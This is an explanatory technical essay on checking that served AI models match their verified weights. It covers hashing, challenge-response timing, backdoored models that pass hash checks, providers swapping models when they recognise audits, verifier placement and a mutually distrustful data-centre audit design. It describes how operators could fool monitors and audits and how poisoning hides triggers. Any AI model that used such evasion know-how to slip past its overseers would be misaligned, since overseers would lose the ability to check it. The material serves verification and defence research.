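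Inspection can be slow and inconclusive. Google sends fewer than 10% of its defective chips back to their makers, choosing those that seem most worth studying. Mitra and colleagues report that the makers found no fault in 36% of these, and that another 7% were damaged in transit. Experts can take several months to prove whether a single chip is defective. Privacy rules can also limit inspection. At Anthropic, rules protecting users' conversations kept engineers from examining many of the requests they needed to reproduce the bugs. A verification agreement therefore has to specify in advance what inspectors may see.

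### Deterring a cheater who must stay hidden

A verifier doesn't need to catch every violation if it can make cheating a bad bet. Cankaya adopts a model from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, in which the attacker is a covert adversary: it will cheat only if it expects to remain undetected. Let p be the chance of detection, C the cost of exposure and G the gain from cheating. Cheating doesn't pay if

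pC > G.

An openly hostile attacker can fail many times and try again, but a covert adversary has to stay hidden every time. Cankaya argues that defending against a covert adversary therefore takes far fewer resources, because random checks need to catch only one violation.

The obvious objection is that a detected mismatch isn't the same as exposure. The cheater can blame a software bug or a bad chip. Let a be the chance that the verifier eventually attributes the mismatch to cheating. The condition then becomes

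paC > G.

Suppose the check catches half of all violations. If the verifier always recognised those violations as cheating (a = 100%), the loss from exposure would have to be more than twice the gain from cheating to deter it. With a at 9%, as in the base-rate example, the loss would have to be more than 22 times the gain. Treating every mismatch as cheating would raise a to 100%, but Cankaya expects false alarms to make an agreement run this way collapse, and cites the mistaken intelligence on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning.

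Cankaya proposes testing the system before it goes into use, so that both sides know which false mismatches are normal and what causes them. The two sides would also agree on a series of steps, each disclosing more than the last, that must end by attributing the mismatch to either a fault or malice. This is the right aim, but Cankaya does not specify the procedure, and Google's experience with returned chips suggests that some cases will remain unresolved.

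The verifier doesn't have to resolve each mismatch if the two sides set a limit on the total number. Suppose it makes 10,000 checks a month and 1 in 1,000 fails for honest reasons, so it should see about ten mismatches a month. If the limit is 20 and the failures are independent, an honest prover will exceed it in about 0.16% of months, or once in 50 years. A cheater who adds ten mismatches a month will exceed it in 44% of months. One who adds only two will exceed it in about 1% of months and could continue for years, but could falsify only about 0.02% of requests.

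Reducing honest failures makes it much harder for a cheater to pass off mismatches as accidents. If only 1 honest check in 100,000 failed, the verifier would expect one mismatch every ten months, and two in the same month would be suspicious. This is a strong argument for exact re-execution over a loose tolerance, even when exact re-execution takes more resources. Combining independent checks helps in the same way. If two such checks each fail by accident once in 1,000 times, both will fail on the same request only once in a million.

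Hardware faults remain the hardest excuse to disprove. A cheating prover can practise on its own copy of the verification system and learn which violations look like faults. If it blames a particular chip, the verifier can test that chip. But at Google's median error rate, a defective chip would have only about a 14% chance of producing an error in a week of continuous testing, so a week without errors would be weak evidence that the chip is sound. The verifier can still have the chip replaced and see whether the mismatches stop. It can also track how many chips the prover blames. In a data centre with 10,000 chips, about ten should have such a defect, so blaming 50 would be grounds for suspicion.

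## What a match establishes

A match shows that whoever answered the challenge could at that moment compute the expected value from the data the check covers. For H(n || W), the responder must have had access to every byte of the weights W after learning the nonce n.

Customers usually want to know whether the system answering their requests is safe to rely on. To infer from a match that it is, they also need to know that the reference model behaves well, that the check covers everything that affects the answers, that nothing has changed since the check, and that the machine that responded is the one serving customers.

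### A harmful model can match its reference value

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as a certain phrase. If someone plants a backdoor before the developer hashes the model, the reference value comes from the backdoored model, and every faithful copy will match it. Jin and colleagues give the example of an employee who creates a backdoor by adding samples to the training data and removes them after training, so anyone who inspects the data later will find nothing wrong.

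*A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* announces a contest with seven models, each with a published SHA-256 checksum. One model has a backdoor, and contestants must find the exact sentence that triggers it. The checksums let contestants confirm that they have the right files, but don't help them identify the backdoored one. The organisers also tried published backdoor scanners, and report that every scanner that could run on a language model missed the backdoor and a couple rated a clean model as more suspicious.

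In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) likewise call it challenging to find a backdoor without knowing the attack and its trigger. An auditor can instead check the training before anyone computes a reference value. In *PoTS* (2025), the auditor starts from the same weights as the developer, repeats a training step on the same batch of data, and measures the distance between the two results. The auditor uses its own repeated runs to see how much honest results vary, and treats a larger distance as a warning. This can expose a developer who secretly trains on other data. But if the agreed data already contain poisoned examples, the auditor will reproduce the backdoor too.

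A model can also be unsafe without a backdoor. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* reports that running a model in protected hardware doesn't stop it from revealing private inputs in its answers, particularly when someone words a question to draw them out. The hardware would sign a leaking answer just as it would a harmless one. The system's designers therefore had to change the model's behaviour separately, through extra training and an output filter.

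Somebody therefore has to evaluate the model's behaviour, and a provider can cheat on that evaluation too. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) attacks schemes in which a provider proves cryptographically that its secret model performs well on an audit dataset. Manipulating the training data produced a model whose certified accuracy on the audit data was over 99%, but whose accuracy on fresh samples from the same distribution was below 30%. The proof was sound, but accuracy on the audit data didn't reflect how the model would behave in use. An evaluator can make this harder by choosing the test data only after the provider has committed to the weights. Even then, ordinary test data will almost never contain a secret trigger.

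An evaluation also applies only to the weights the evaluator tested. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) considers a provider that passes an evaluation with one model and then serves another. To prevent this, it requires the provider to prove with each answer that the weights it used have the same hash as the evaluated ones. *Safety cases we can check together*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that developers publish a hash for every version they deploy, record the safety evaluation inside a trusted execution environment, and place an identical copy of the model in escrow. With these measures, a customer could at least use a match to find the right test results.

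### Parts that the fingerprint leaves out

*The name is not the model* describes a test that sent the same 100 harmful requests to Google's gemini-3.1-pro-preview by two routes. Eleven graders judged the model's behaviour harmful on 57% of the requests by one route and 12% by the other, although both routes reported the same model version. The author found signs of a hidden instruction, and if that caused the difference, a hash of the weights would have been the same on both routes. This is one person's test of one model, but it suggests how much such a hash could miss.

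The obvious remedy is to cover more parts of the system. The Trusted Model Environment issues signed statements for its output filter as well as for the adapter and the system prompt. The filter consists of two further language models, one that looks for leaks and one that rewrites answers containing them, and each has its own signed statements. Without those statements, an operator could replace the model that rewrites the answers, and the main model's fingerprint would still match.

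Tools are harder to cover. An operator can hash the code that runs a web search, but the search results may change every hour. The operator can also hash each result as part of the model's input, which records what the model received but not whether the result was true.

*AEX* addresses coverage by letting the customer check a signed record of each exchange. Suppose a request passes through a reseller on its way to a provider. The provider hashes the request it received and the answer it produced, and signs the two hashes together. The customer hashes the original request and compares the result with the provider's hash of the request. If the reseller secretly added an instruction, the two hashes differ. A reseller the customer trusts may change the request openly by signing a receipt with the hashes of the request before and after the change.

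Some changes to a request are harmless, such as a gateway adding a tracking number, so the customer can limit the hash to certain fields. The record also lists which of those fields were absent, so that nobody can fill one in without being detected.

The paper is unusually explicit about what a valid record does not prove:

- that the answer is true
- that the provider used particular weights or hardware
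- that there were no hidden prompts, private searches or policy text on the server
- that the customer can see every intermediate version of the answer
- that the changes made by trusted intermediaries were correct, reasonable or as small as possible

The prototype's tests illustrate the second point. All 100 timed runs ended with a fully verified record, even though a simple simulator, not a language model, produced the answers. This was a sensible way to test the protocol, but it shows that a valid record doesn't establish which model produced the answers, or whether any model did. The customer's check will also pass if the provider adds a hidden prompt after hashing the request.

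*AEX* suggests combining the records with attestation, so that the customer first verifies the software that signs them. The customer then needs to trust the hardware manufacturer and someone who has read the code.

### Changes after the check

A match applies only to the time of the check, because an operator can load a different model a minute later. The unverified period is longest when a system hashes its weights only once, at startup, and relies on that result for months.

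One remedy is to hash the copy that the program will use. The Trusted Model Environment does this for private inputs by hashing them in protected memory, where outside software can't alter them. If data don't fit there, the program checks them against the original hash each time it reads them, so it detects any later change before using them. Repeating the whole hash of a model's weights for every answer would be far too slow.

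A verifier can also make its checks unpredictable. Suppose it checks at random moments, λ times a day on average, and the wrong model runs for a total of t days. The chance that at least one check falls within that time is

1 − e^(−λt).

With one check a day on average, the verifier has a 95% chance of catching a substitution that lasts three days, but only a 4% chance of catching one that lasts an hour. If the operator switches models for an hour every night, the chance of catching at least one switch rises to 71% over 30 nights. Ten checks a day would give a 34% chance of catching a single one-hour substitution.

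These figures assume that the operator can't restore the right model before its response is due, so an unannounced hash check still needs a tight deadline. Re-executing logged answers avoids this problem because the operator has already committed to them, but it works only if the log contains the answers customers received.

### A responder that does not serve the users

An operator with two systems can answer every challenge correctly and on time without switching models back. It can keep the genuine model on one server for challenges and give customers a cheaper model from other servers.

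Tests that compare a model's answers can check the servers that customers use. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) compared samples from commercial services with samples from the published weights and found that 11 of 31 endpoints differed in the summer of 2024. But a provider that recognises a test can send it to the genuine model.

*Trust from afar*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, studies this problem using GPT-2. It treats challenge and response as a hypothesis test, in which the verifier starts by assuming that the trusted reference model is answering and looks for evidence that it is not. The paper examines how many queries the verifier needs to detect fine-tuned, compressed and backdoored models, and an adaptive responder that switches between models.

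The number of challenges needed to detect a change depended mainly on the choice of challenges, and less on how the model had changed. The switching responder passed challenges made of repeated tokens, but a single challenge that mixed different kinds of prompt exposed it. The backdoored model passed every ordinary set of challenges, but one query was enough to detect it when the verifier designed its probes around the trigger.

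The sampling formula helps explain this. If a fine-tuned model gives detectably different answers to 30% of one set of challenges, nine queries give a 96% chance of finding a difference. If it differs on only 1% of another set, the verifier needs 299 queries for a 95% chance. For a backdoor, the chance of detection is close to zero unless a challenge contains the trigger, in which case it is nearly 100%. The single-query result is therefore less encouraging than it sounds, because it requires the verifier to know the trigger, and finding the trigger is the hardest part of the problem.

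The study's conclusion that no statistical test alone can rule out a switch of models during an audit follows from a short calculation. Let α be the chance that the test wrongly flags an honest provider. If a dishonest provider recognises every test query and answers it with the genuine model, the verifier receives exactly the kind of answers an honest provider would send, so

P(flag | switching) = P(flag | honest) = α.

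More queries don't help, because they all go to the genuine model. A more sensitive test doesn't help either. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) identifies models from the distribution of single output tokens, where many earlier methods need long texts, but the same equation applies.

The verifier can make its queries look like ordinary requests and send them from ordinary customer accounts. If the provider fails to recognise one query in 100, and the substitute's answer to such a query reveals the switching half the time, about 600 queries give the verifier a 95% chance of detecting it. This narrows the gap as long as the provider fails to recognise some of the queries.

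### Tying each answer to the model

A stronger remedy is to make the customer's answer part of the check. *Trust from afar* proposes that the provider commit to its model and attach a zero-knowledge proof to each response, showing that the committed model produced it. A dishonest provider then can't pass the check by running the genuine model on another server, because the proof must cover the answer that the customer received. The customer still needs a trustworthy reference value to compare with the commitment.

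A signature alone doesn't establish which model produced a response. *Who Audits the Auditor?* (2026) describes a fraud-detection service that registers its model's hash on a blockchain and includes the hash in every signed response. The paper acknowledges that an attacker who takes over the server can still run a different model. According to the paper, a discrepancy should appear if the attacker can't forge the registered hash, but the attacker could copy the public hash into each response.

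Encryption can tie the answer to a particular machine. In the Trusted Model Environment, customers encrypt their requests so that only the protected environment can read them, and the server around it passes the messages on. Another machine can't answer a request because it can't decrypt it. The customer again relies on the hardware and on the measured program, which must not forward the decrypted request elsewhere.

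Other schemes make the provider commit to evidence about every answer, but the verifier checks only some of it. CCSD UBA, at the University of Buenos Aires, describes one called CommitLLM, which adds 12–14% to the provider's work. In a routine audit, an ordinary processor can check an answer from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in 1.3 milliseconds per token.

Liu (2026), in *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs*, shows why the commitment has to come first. An earlier method, SVIP, asks for evidence from inside the model after the customer has received the answer. A provider can serve the customer from a cheap model and then run the advertised one to produce the evidence. In Liu's method, the provider works as follows:

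1. For each token of the answer, it uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks activations down into separate features, and records the 32 strongest features.
2. It sends the customer the answer together with a Merkle root of these records.
3. The verifier picks random positions, and the provider opens the records for them.
4. The verifier compares the features with reference values from the advertised model and rejects the answer if they differ too much.

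The method rejected all 17 substitutes and imitations that Liu tried, while a comparable version of SVIP accepted them. It added at most 2.1% to the running time when the server handled 32 requests at once, but 18.5% when it handled only one. Liu tested only small models, with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. Liu also set the threshold at the highest score among the honest runs, so none of those runs could produce a false mismatch. The data are compatible with a false mismatch rate of up to 2.6%.

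As with activation fingerprints, the provider can still have a cheaper model write the answer and then run the advertised one over the finished text. Liu argues that this saves little, because on the one system tested it took 97% as long as honest service. A provider with a much smaller substitute or spare hardware might save more, and Liu doesn't claim that the result holds for other systems. The argument also assumes that the provider wants to save money. A provider that wanted to change what the customer reads could accept the cost of running both models.

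## Internal, standalone and external verifiers

Most customers will never send a challenge themselves. They will read a verdict, such as a green tick on a provider's web page or a line in an audit report, and have to trust whoever put it there. A provider that can edit the page can show a false verdict even if the hash function is sound.

Where a verifier runs and who controls it largely determine who can alter its verdict. An internal verifier runs inside the system it checks, on the same hardware and under the same operator. A standalone verifier has its own hardware and keys and sits beside the system. An external verifier belongs to someone other than the operator, such as a regulator or a customer. These categories can overlap. For example, a device that a regulator installs next to a provider's servers is both standalone and external.

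Researchers use these terms loosely. Ivanov and colleagues call SAGE's verifier "local" because it runs on the same machine as the GPU, although its enclave should withstand an attacker who controls the operating system. Spoczynski and Melara treat a check on the CPU as separate from the model, even though both are in one server. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a study of how states could check each other's compliance with AI agreements, Harack, Trager and colleagues distinguish on-chip from off-chip mechanisms. These labels describe where a mechanism is but not who controls it.

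### Five jobs behind one verdict

A verifier does five jobs, and they don't all have to happen in the same place.

1. It holds the reference value. Someone who can replace this value can make any model pass.
2. It draws the challenge. Someone who learns the nonce in advance can prepare the response.
3. It recomputes the expected response. Someone who controls this step can copy the prover's response and present it as the expected one.
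4. It compares the two values and, in a timed check, reads the clock. A change to one line of code can turn every mismatch into a match.
5. It reports the verdict. Someone who controls the report can write "pass" whatever the comparison showed, or send last week's verdict again.

An operator who controls even one of these jobs can therefore get a false pass. The report is the easiest to protect. The verifier can sign each verdict together with the challenge, the time and the machine's identity, using a key that the operator can't reach.

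Several systems divide verification between an enclave and an outside party. SAGE's enclave chooses the challenges, recomputes the checksums and measures the time, but an outside party has to attest the enclave before relying on its verdict. In AFTUNE, as Jin and colleagues describe it, the customer chooses what to check, and an enclave on the provider's premises recomputes it and sends out only the result.

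Harack and colleagues suggest drawing the challenge in one place and recomputing the response in another. A chip would have to answer a question about the model in its memory within about 50 milliseconds, too little time to load the model from elsewhere. A neutral computing cluster with a copy of the model would recompute the answers later, in batches. The verifier would draw each challenge just before sending it and would not yet know the right answer, so a prover secretly reading the verifier's messages would gain nothing. The verifier could also challenge all the declared chips at once, so that no chip could answer in place of another.

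Harack and colleagues leave the design of such a challenge to future work. The GPU memory test by Monfared and colleagues is similar but uses a block of random data instead of a model.

### One weight check in three places

Suppose someone wants to know whether a server still has the right 140 GB of weights.

An internal verifier is a program on that server. It reads the weights from memory, hashes them and compares the result with a stored hash. It doesn't need a nonce, because it computes the hash itself. It also works when the weights are secret, since they never leave the machine. The program can also examine the adapter, the system prompt, the serving code and the requests.

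It can also repeat the check often. Spoczynski and Melara say that GPU memory can deliver 1 TB a second or more, so reading 140 GB takes about 0.14 seconds, though hashing it takes longer. Their paper includes an example command that checks a running model every 30 seconds and sends alerts to a web address. If the hashing can keep up, a model that an intruder replaced for an hour would be checked 120 times in that hour.

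But anyone who takes over the server controls all five jobs. An intruder with administrator rights can overwrite the stored hash, or replace the program with one that always reports a pass. One possible attack Spoczynski and Melara list is altering GPU firmware so that it gives false measurements. They also warn that operators may save and reuse the results of slow checks. A saved result can become outdated, and an attacker can alter it without touching the check itself.

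An internal verifier also shares almost all the server's faults. A defective chip can corrupt the hash as well as the answers, and if the server crashes, the checks stop. An intruder could switch the verifier off. Whoever receives the alerts should therefore expect a regular signal that all is well and treat its absence as a failure. With that precaution, an internal verifier is a cheap way for an operator to find damaged files, failed updates and intruders who haven't gained full control, but it gives little reassurance to a customer who suspects the operator.

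A standalone verifier could be a small computer connected to the server by a short cable. It has its own random number generator, clock, signing key and copy of the weights. It challenges the server for a tree hash of all the weights and checks the response against its own copy. An intruder on the server can no longer change the reference value or the verdict, and has to produce the correct response without the correct model.

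The short cable makes precise timing possible. Ivanov and colleagues put the delay between a CPU and a GPU in the same machine at about 500 nanoseconds. A nearby box would add to that, but far less than the milliseconds a message often takes over the internet. The box draws its own nonces, so it can compute the expected responses in advance. An ordinary processor that needs seven minutes for each response could prepare about 200 a day.

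The box has less information than a program on the server, because it receives only what the server sends. It can't check whether the server uses those weights to answer customers. The operator could even move the cable to another server.

The main difficulty is protecting the box physically. An operator that keeps it in its own building can try to open it and extract the key. Harack and colleagues think nobody should rely on any control built into hardware to which a capable state has unrestricted physical access. So someone the operator doesn't control has to seal, watch or regularly inspect the box.

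The alternative is to build the verifier into the AI chip, where it is harder to tamper with and closer to the computation. Harack and colleagues point out that this would take at least a few years, because new chips would have to replace existing ones. The parties to an agreement would also need to inspect how companies design and make the chips, or accept that there might be a back door. Companies would resist such inspections to protect trade secrets. A separate box is easier for both sides to examine, especially if it uses older and simpler chips, but simple chips may also be easier to attack.

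An external verifier could be a regulator in another city. If the weights are public, the regulator can download them and repeat the box's calculation. The operator then controls none of the five jobs, and the regulator shares few faults with the server unless both use the same software or suppliers.

If the weights are secret, the regulator needs another way to check them. It could ask the operator for random chunks and check them against a Merkle root, rely on a signature from trusted hardware, or examine the weights on the operator's premises. Each option makes the regulator partly dependent on others again. Someone who has seen the right model has to supply the Merkle root, the signature depends on the hardware manufacturer, and the operator sets the terms of a visit.

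Distance also limits what the regulator can learn. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, 300 chunks of 1 MiB take about 2.5 seconds to arrive. A fast disk can read them in about 0.02 seconds, a delay that could easily be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation in network timing. The regulator would therefore learn that the server has access to the weights, but not whether they are in memory. How often the regulator can check depends on its legal powers or its contract.

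| | Internal | Standalone | External |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could falsify the verdict | The operator, or an intruder who controls the server | Anyone who can open the box or change its copy of the weights | The external party's own staff, or whoever supplies its reference value |
| What the verifier sees | Weights, settings and requests | The server's responses and their exact timing | The responses, and whatever else the operator has to disclose |
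| Speed and frequency | Every few seconds or minutes | Precise timing, with about 200 full checks a day on a CPU | Coarse timing, as often as the law or contract allows |
| Faults shared with the system | Nearly all, including chips, memory, drivers and power | Power and building, and any common parts | Few, apart from common software or suppliers |

### PublicCheck and what followed

Researchers worried about checks under the provider's control before large language models became common. *PublicCheck* (Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2022) studied companies that run other people's models in the cloud and sell access to them. It distinguished private verification, which requires full access to the model and an honest party to run the check, from public verification, which any user can run. Most methods at the time were private.

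Wang and colleagues argued that users couldn't rely on private checks because the provider could tamper with the results. For example, a provider could alter a model and then offer customers a check based on the hash of the altered version. They also considered it unfair to let a provider validate its own service when it could profit from cheating.

Their alternative, for image classifiers, uses images close to the boundary between two classes, where a small change to the model is likely to change the label.

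1. The developer gives a copy of the model to a verification server run by a trusted third party.
2. The server generates many such images and records the label the genuine model gives to each.
3. A customer pays for a small set of images with their labels. About seven were enough in the experiments.
4. The customer sends the images to the provider as ordinary requests.
5. If any label differs, the customer concludes that the model has changed.

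The third party holds the reference values, draws the challenges and computes the expected answers, while the customer makes the comparison and reads the verdict directly, so the provider does none of the five jobs. Wang and colleagues assumed that the provider might have collected earlier test images, so each customer gets new ones, valid for a limited time. They also tried to make the images look normal so the provider wouldn't recognise the test. In their experiments, fewer than ten queries were enough to detect every modification they tested.

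Language models made this approach harder to use, because even an unaltered model can give different answers to the same question. Researchers then turned to statistical tests on many answers or to evidence from inside the model, as in SVIP. Jin and colleagues note that SVIP addresses only the substitution of a cheaper model.

AFTUNE and cryptographic proofs weaken the argument against letting providers help check their own systems. Wang and colleagues were right that users need a result the provider can't alter, but with either method the provider's machines can do most of the computing.

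PublicCheck also moved much of the trust to the third party. If an employee there gave the provider the test images and their labels, the provider could pass with any model.

### Who checks the verifier

One answer is to use several verifiers. Suppose attackers have a 10% chance of compromising each of three independent verifiers. Suppose also that a compromised verifier accepts a bad system or rejects a good one, whichever the attackers want, and that uncompromised verifiers never make mistakes.

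If all three have to accept, attackers can get a bad system through only by compromising all three, which has a probability of

0.1³ = 0.1%.

But a single compromised verifier can now block a good system. The probability that there is at least one is

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%.

If a majority is enough, attackers need at least two verifiers, either to get a bad system through or to block a good one. The probability of this is

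3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

A blocked verdict is visible and can lead to an investigation, whereas a wrongful acceptance may go unnoticed for years. Unanimity therefore makes sense for rare, high-stakes decisions. It would be hard to use for daily checks, because a compromised verifier could block every verdict until someone found and replaced it. A majority vote among five verifiers would reduce both kinds of error to about 0.9%.

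These figures assume that the verifiers are independent. Harack and colleagues set the same condition for combining different kinds of checks. If a cheat has a 20% chance of beating one check and a 5% chance of beating another, the chance of beating both is 1%, but only if success against one doesn't help with the other.

Three verifiers that use the same hashing library share a weak point. Let s be the chance that attackers compromise a shared part and so control all three verifiers, and r the chance that they compromise a given verifier separately. In the table, the total risk for each verifier is fixed at 10%, so 1 − (1 − s)(1 − r) = 0.1. If acceptance requires unanimity, the chance of wrongful acceptance is s + (1 − s)r³.

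| Chance of compromising the shared part | Wrongful acceptance with unanimity | Wrongful acceptance with a majority | At least one bad verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 2.8% | 27% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 3.3% | 26% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 19% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

When all three verifiers must agree to accept a system, a 1% risk in the part they share makes wrongful acceptance about 11 times as likely. At 5%, the second and third verifiers add very little protection, even though each verifier looks as reliable as before.

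Shared parts are easy to overlook. Harack and colleagues note that the credibility of a digital claim usually depends on every layer beneath it, from the application and the operating system down to the chips and their supply chain. Three verifiers from three companies may all run on processors from one manufacturer. If they also downloaded the reference value from the same website, all three would accept a forged value posted there, even if their machines differ.

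The verifiers should therefore differ in hardware, software and staff, and obtain the reference value by separate routes. However, separately written programs are more likely to encode the same model differently and produce false mismatches. A precise specification of the encoding reduces that risk, but all the programs may repeat any mistake in it.

The parties could also test a verifier by giving it a deliberately altered model and checking whether it reports a mismatch. This resembles a practice Jin and colleagues mention from volunteer computing projects, which spread calculations over many people's computers and included tasks with known answers to reduce errors. The test should reveal a verifier that is broken or accepts everything, but a verifier with a back door that accepts only the attackers' model would still pass.

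Someone then has to check the testers, a problem Harack and colleagues call "Who watches the watchers?" Their main concern is that a verifier running secret tests on a state's AI model could use those tests to spy. They suggest giving neutral states more access, publishing programs that examine the secret tests, and having several parties develop tests separately and compare results. They don't claim that these measures fully solve the problem.

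A check on weights is easier to supervise because it needs no secret test questions. If the verifier publishes the nonce and the signed response, anyone with a copy of the weights can repeat the calculation, even years later. This would expose a bug or a verdict that contradicts the response, but not a verifier that used its own copy of the weights to compute the correct response and secretly gave it to the operator. Nobody can repeat the timing, so a false claim that a response met the deadline would be much harder to disprove.

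### The audit rules and commitments of 2026

The main audit duties and commitments of 2026 don't appear to call for this kind of check. An Illinois law, SB 315, will require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 at the earliest. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor will examine whether the developer complies with the law and assess its internal controls. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary, so an auditor could perhaps ask to hash a model in use, but the audit has a different purpose. In September, leading AI companies signed a White House accord that commits them to independent external auditors. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* stresses that this oversight is voluntary and that the companies still have considerable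 control over what outsiders can see. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company, may be better placed to make the check. Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, have access at Anthropic similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams, but NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they can't see the model's architecture. They would need the architecture to write their own program for re-execution. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, four outside groups can get access to source code and saved versions of models at OpenAI. They could in principle compare the hash of a saved version with that of the model in use, but their first assessments are about alignment and safeguards.

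## Auditing a data centre when neither side trusts the other

Suppose two rival states agree to limit the AI systems they build and use. Each wants to check the other's data centres, but neither will reveal its weights or its customers' data, and neither trusts the other's chips. Cankaya designed a verification system for this case, assuming the worst of both sides. The operator may be a government that conspires with all its companies to break the agreement. The verifier may be a similar alliance that wants to steal the operator's weights, code and training data.

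It is reasonable to distrust chips. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip without adding any circuits, by changing only the traces of other elements that manufacturers add to silicon. Even an electron microscope could hardly detect the change. Nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and by Cankaya's account they succeeded only with extremely simple chips. In the proposed system, each side therefore relies on its own machines, which check each other. The two sides have to agree only on parts simple enough to inspect, such as glass fibres.

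Checking stored weights wouldn't be enough here, because the agreement may also ban certain uses of permitted models, such as secret influence campaigns. Cankaya considers this the hardest violation to detect. The verifier needs evidence about individual requests to find it.

### One request from arrival to audit

A customer sends a request to a pod, a group of a few hundred AI chips that work together. The verifier has installed a network tap on the cable connecting the pod to the outside world, to copy the traffic.

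1. The request reaches the pod, and the answer returns over the same link. The tap sees a stream of bytes in which this request is mixed with file transfers and other customers' requests.
2. The tap hashes the stream in groups of packets. It uses fixed circuits instead of software, which leaves attackers less to exploit, and it can't tell where one request ends and the next begins.
3. The hashes go to both the operator and the verifier, who store them and note when they arrived.
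4. The operator recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic.
5. The operator keeps the plaintext (the readable traffic) and writes a manifest that states which hashes belong to which request.

The operator has now committed to its traffic, and the verifier has only hashes. The audit can take place at any time while the records exist.

6. The verifier names some of the hashes at random. Its message travels over a one-way link with a laser at one end and only a light sensor at the other.
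7. The operator sends the matching plaintext to an isolated room in its own facility. It adds the manifest and the details needed for exact re-execution, such as batch sizes.
8. The room contains at least three separate groups of machines. The operator trusts one group, the verifier another and a third party the last. Each group hashes the plaintext and compares the result with the tap's hashes.
9. Each group reassembles the request and runs the claimed model on it again.
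10. Each group checks the work against the agreement, for example whether the model is on the permitted list and whether the customer used it for something forbidden.
11. If all the groups reach the same verdict, it leaves the room.

If everything is in order, the verdict may contain only the hashes the verifier named. If not, it can list the hashes of the suspicious data without revealing the data.

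Arms inspectors have used similar arrangements. Cankaya mentions CIVET, a system that analysed radiation readings from nuclear warheads and showed inspectors only whether a warhead had passed.

The verifier can also re-examine old records with better software, so a cheater has to evade programs that don't exist yet. But a violation discovered years later may already have caused harm, so at least some audits have to happen soon after the activity they check.

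### How the operator checks the tap

The tap reads everything customers send, and it sends messages to a rival state. The operator will accept the tap only if the operator can confirm that those messages contain nothing but hashes.

Cankaya's solution is an optical splitter. In the simplest type, the manufacturer fuses the glass cores of two fibres so that light entering through one leaves through both. A splitter has no electronics to hack, and inspectors can examine it under a microscope.

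A splitter on the tap's outgoing fibre gives the operator the same signal that the verifier receives. For a group of packets x, the tap should send H(x). The operator has its own copy of x, so it can compute H(x) and compare the two values. Only one value is correct, so the operator will see a difference if the tap sends part of a customer's message instead. This reverses the usual check, because the operator is recomputing what the verifier's machine produced.

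The operator's equipment then reads the bits and sends them on as a new light signal, so that only the bits leave the building. The operator could alter the hashes at this stage, so another splitter returns a copy of the new signal to the verifier's device, which compares it with the original. The operator could also hold back each batch of hashes here until its own comparison is complete, so that it can discover a leak before the data leaves.

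Correct hashes can still reveal information if the verifier can guess the plaintext. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, consider a service that sends each token of an answer in a separate message. If each message had its own hash and contained nothing else unpredictable, the verifier would have only 200,000 possibilities to try, one for each token in the vocabulary.

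Hashing more text at once makes the text harder to find by guessing. A chip as fast as those used for Bitcoin mining could try about 5.2 × 10^20 hashes in a month. If about 1,000 tokens could plausibly come next at each point, seven tokens give 1,000^7, or 10^21, possibilities, about twice as many as the chip could try in that time. Cankaya and colleagues therefore suggest that each message contain at least ten tokens, or that one hash cover many messages.

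### The blinded executor

Running a large model takes a server full of AI chips, which is too complicated for anyone to rule out sabotage. Each party in the isolated room therefore uses two machines, a fast untrusted one called the executor and a small trusted one called the instructor. The instructor can't run the model, but it can compare hashes and is simple enough to secure.

1. The instructor receives the inputs, such as the prompt, the weights and the random seed, along with the output that the operator claims the model produced.
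2. It passes the inputs to the executor but withholds the claimed output.
3. The executor runs the model and returns its result.
4. The instructor compares this result with the claimed output.

Suppose the operator used a forbidden model to write an answer and now claims that a permitted model wrote it. If the operator had also sabotaged the executor, the executor could return the same answer by copying the claimed output. Hiding that output from the executor prevents the copying, and if the executor runs the permitted model, it will almost certainly produce a different answer.

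Blinding would fail if the operator hid the false answer in the inputs, for instance in a prompt it wrote, and sabotaged the executor to look for it there. But the operator would have to sabotage the executors in the other groups too, because all the groups must agree. A sabotaged executor could more easily return nonsense, which would block the verdict on an honest operator.

The executor can use the same type of GPU as the operator, which avoids the rounding differences between GPU models. Cankaya also cites a research system called TrustGuard as a precedent for pairing a small trusted device with a powerful untrusted one. TrustGuard's small device checks a processor's work before releasing any output. The prototype took only 3,543 lines of hardware design code, few enough that engineers might be able to prove it correct. However, TrustGuard checks the instructions of an ordinary processor,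 and its small device repeats the arithmetic itself.

### A gateway at the edge of the data centre

Cankaya and colleagues give a more detailed design for the hashing device, which they call a Secure Gateway Device. It sits on the data centre's connection to the outside world, just behind the point where the operator decrypts incoming traffic, so it can hash readable requests before they enter the internal network. If the internal traffic is encrypted too, the gateway hashes the encrypted traffic, and the operator keeps the keys for later audits. A large data centre could have many gateways, perhaps one for each pod.

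Either side could try to pass information through hidden channels, which these designs narrow but can't close completely. As one precaution, the gateway overwrites some numbers in the technical part of each message, such as those that identify a connection. The new numbers have to be random, because outsiders who could predict them could hijack connections. Neither side may choose the numbers alone, so the two sides generate them together in a procedure known as a coin flip.

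1. The operator's device picks a random number a, and the verifier's device picks a random number b.
2. Each device sends the other a commitment to its number.
3. After both commitments have arrived, the devices reveal a and b and check them against the commitments.
4. Both devices compute

r = a ⊕ b,

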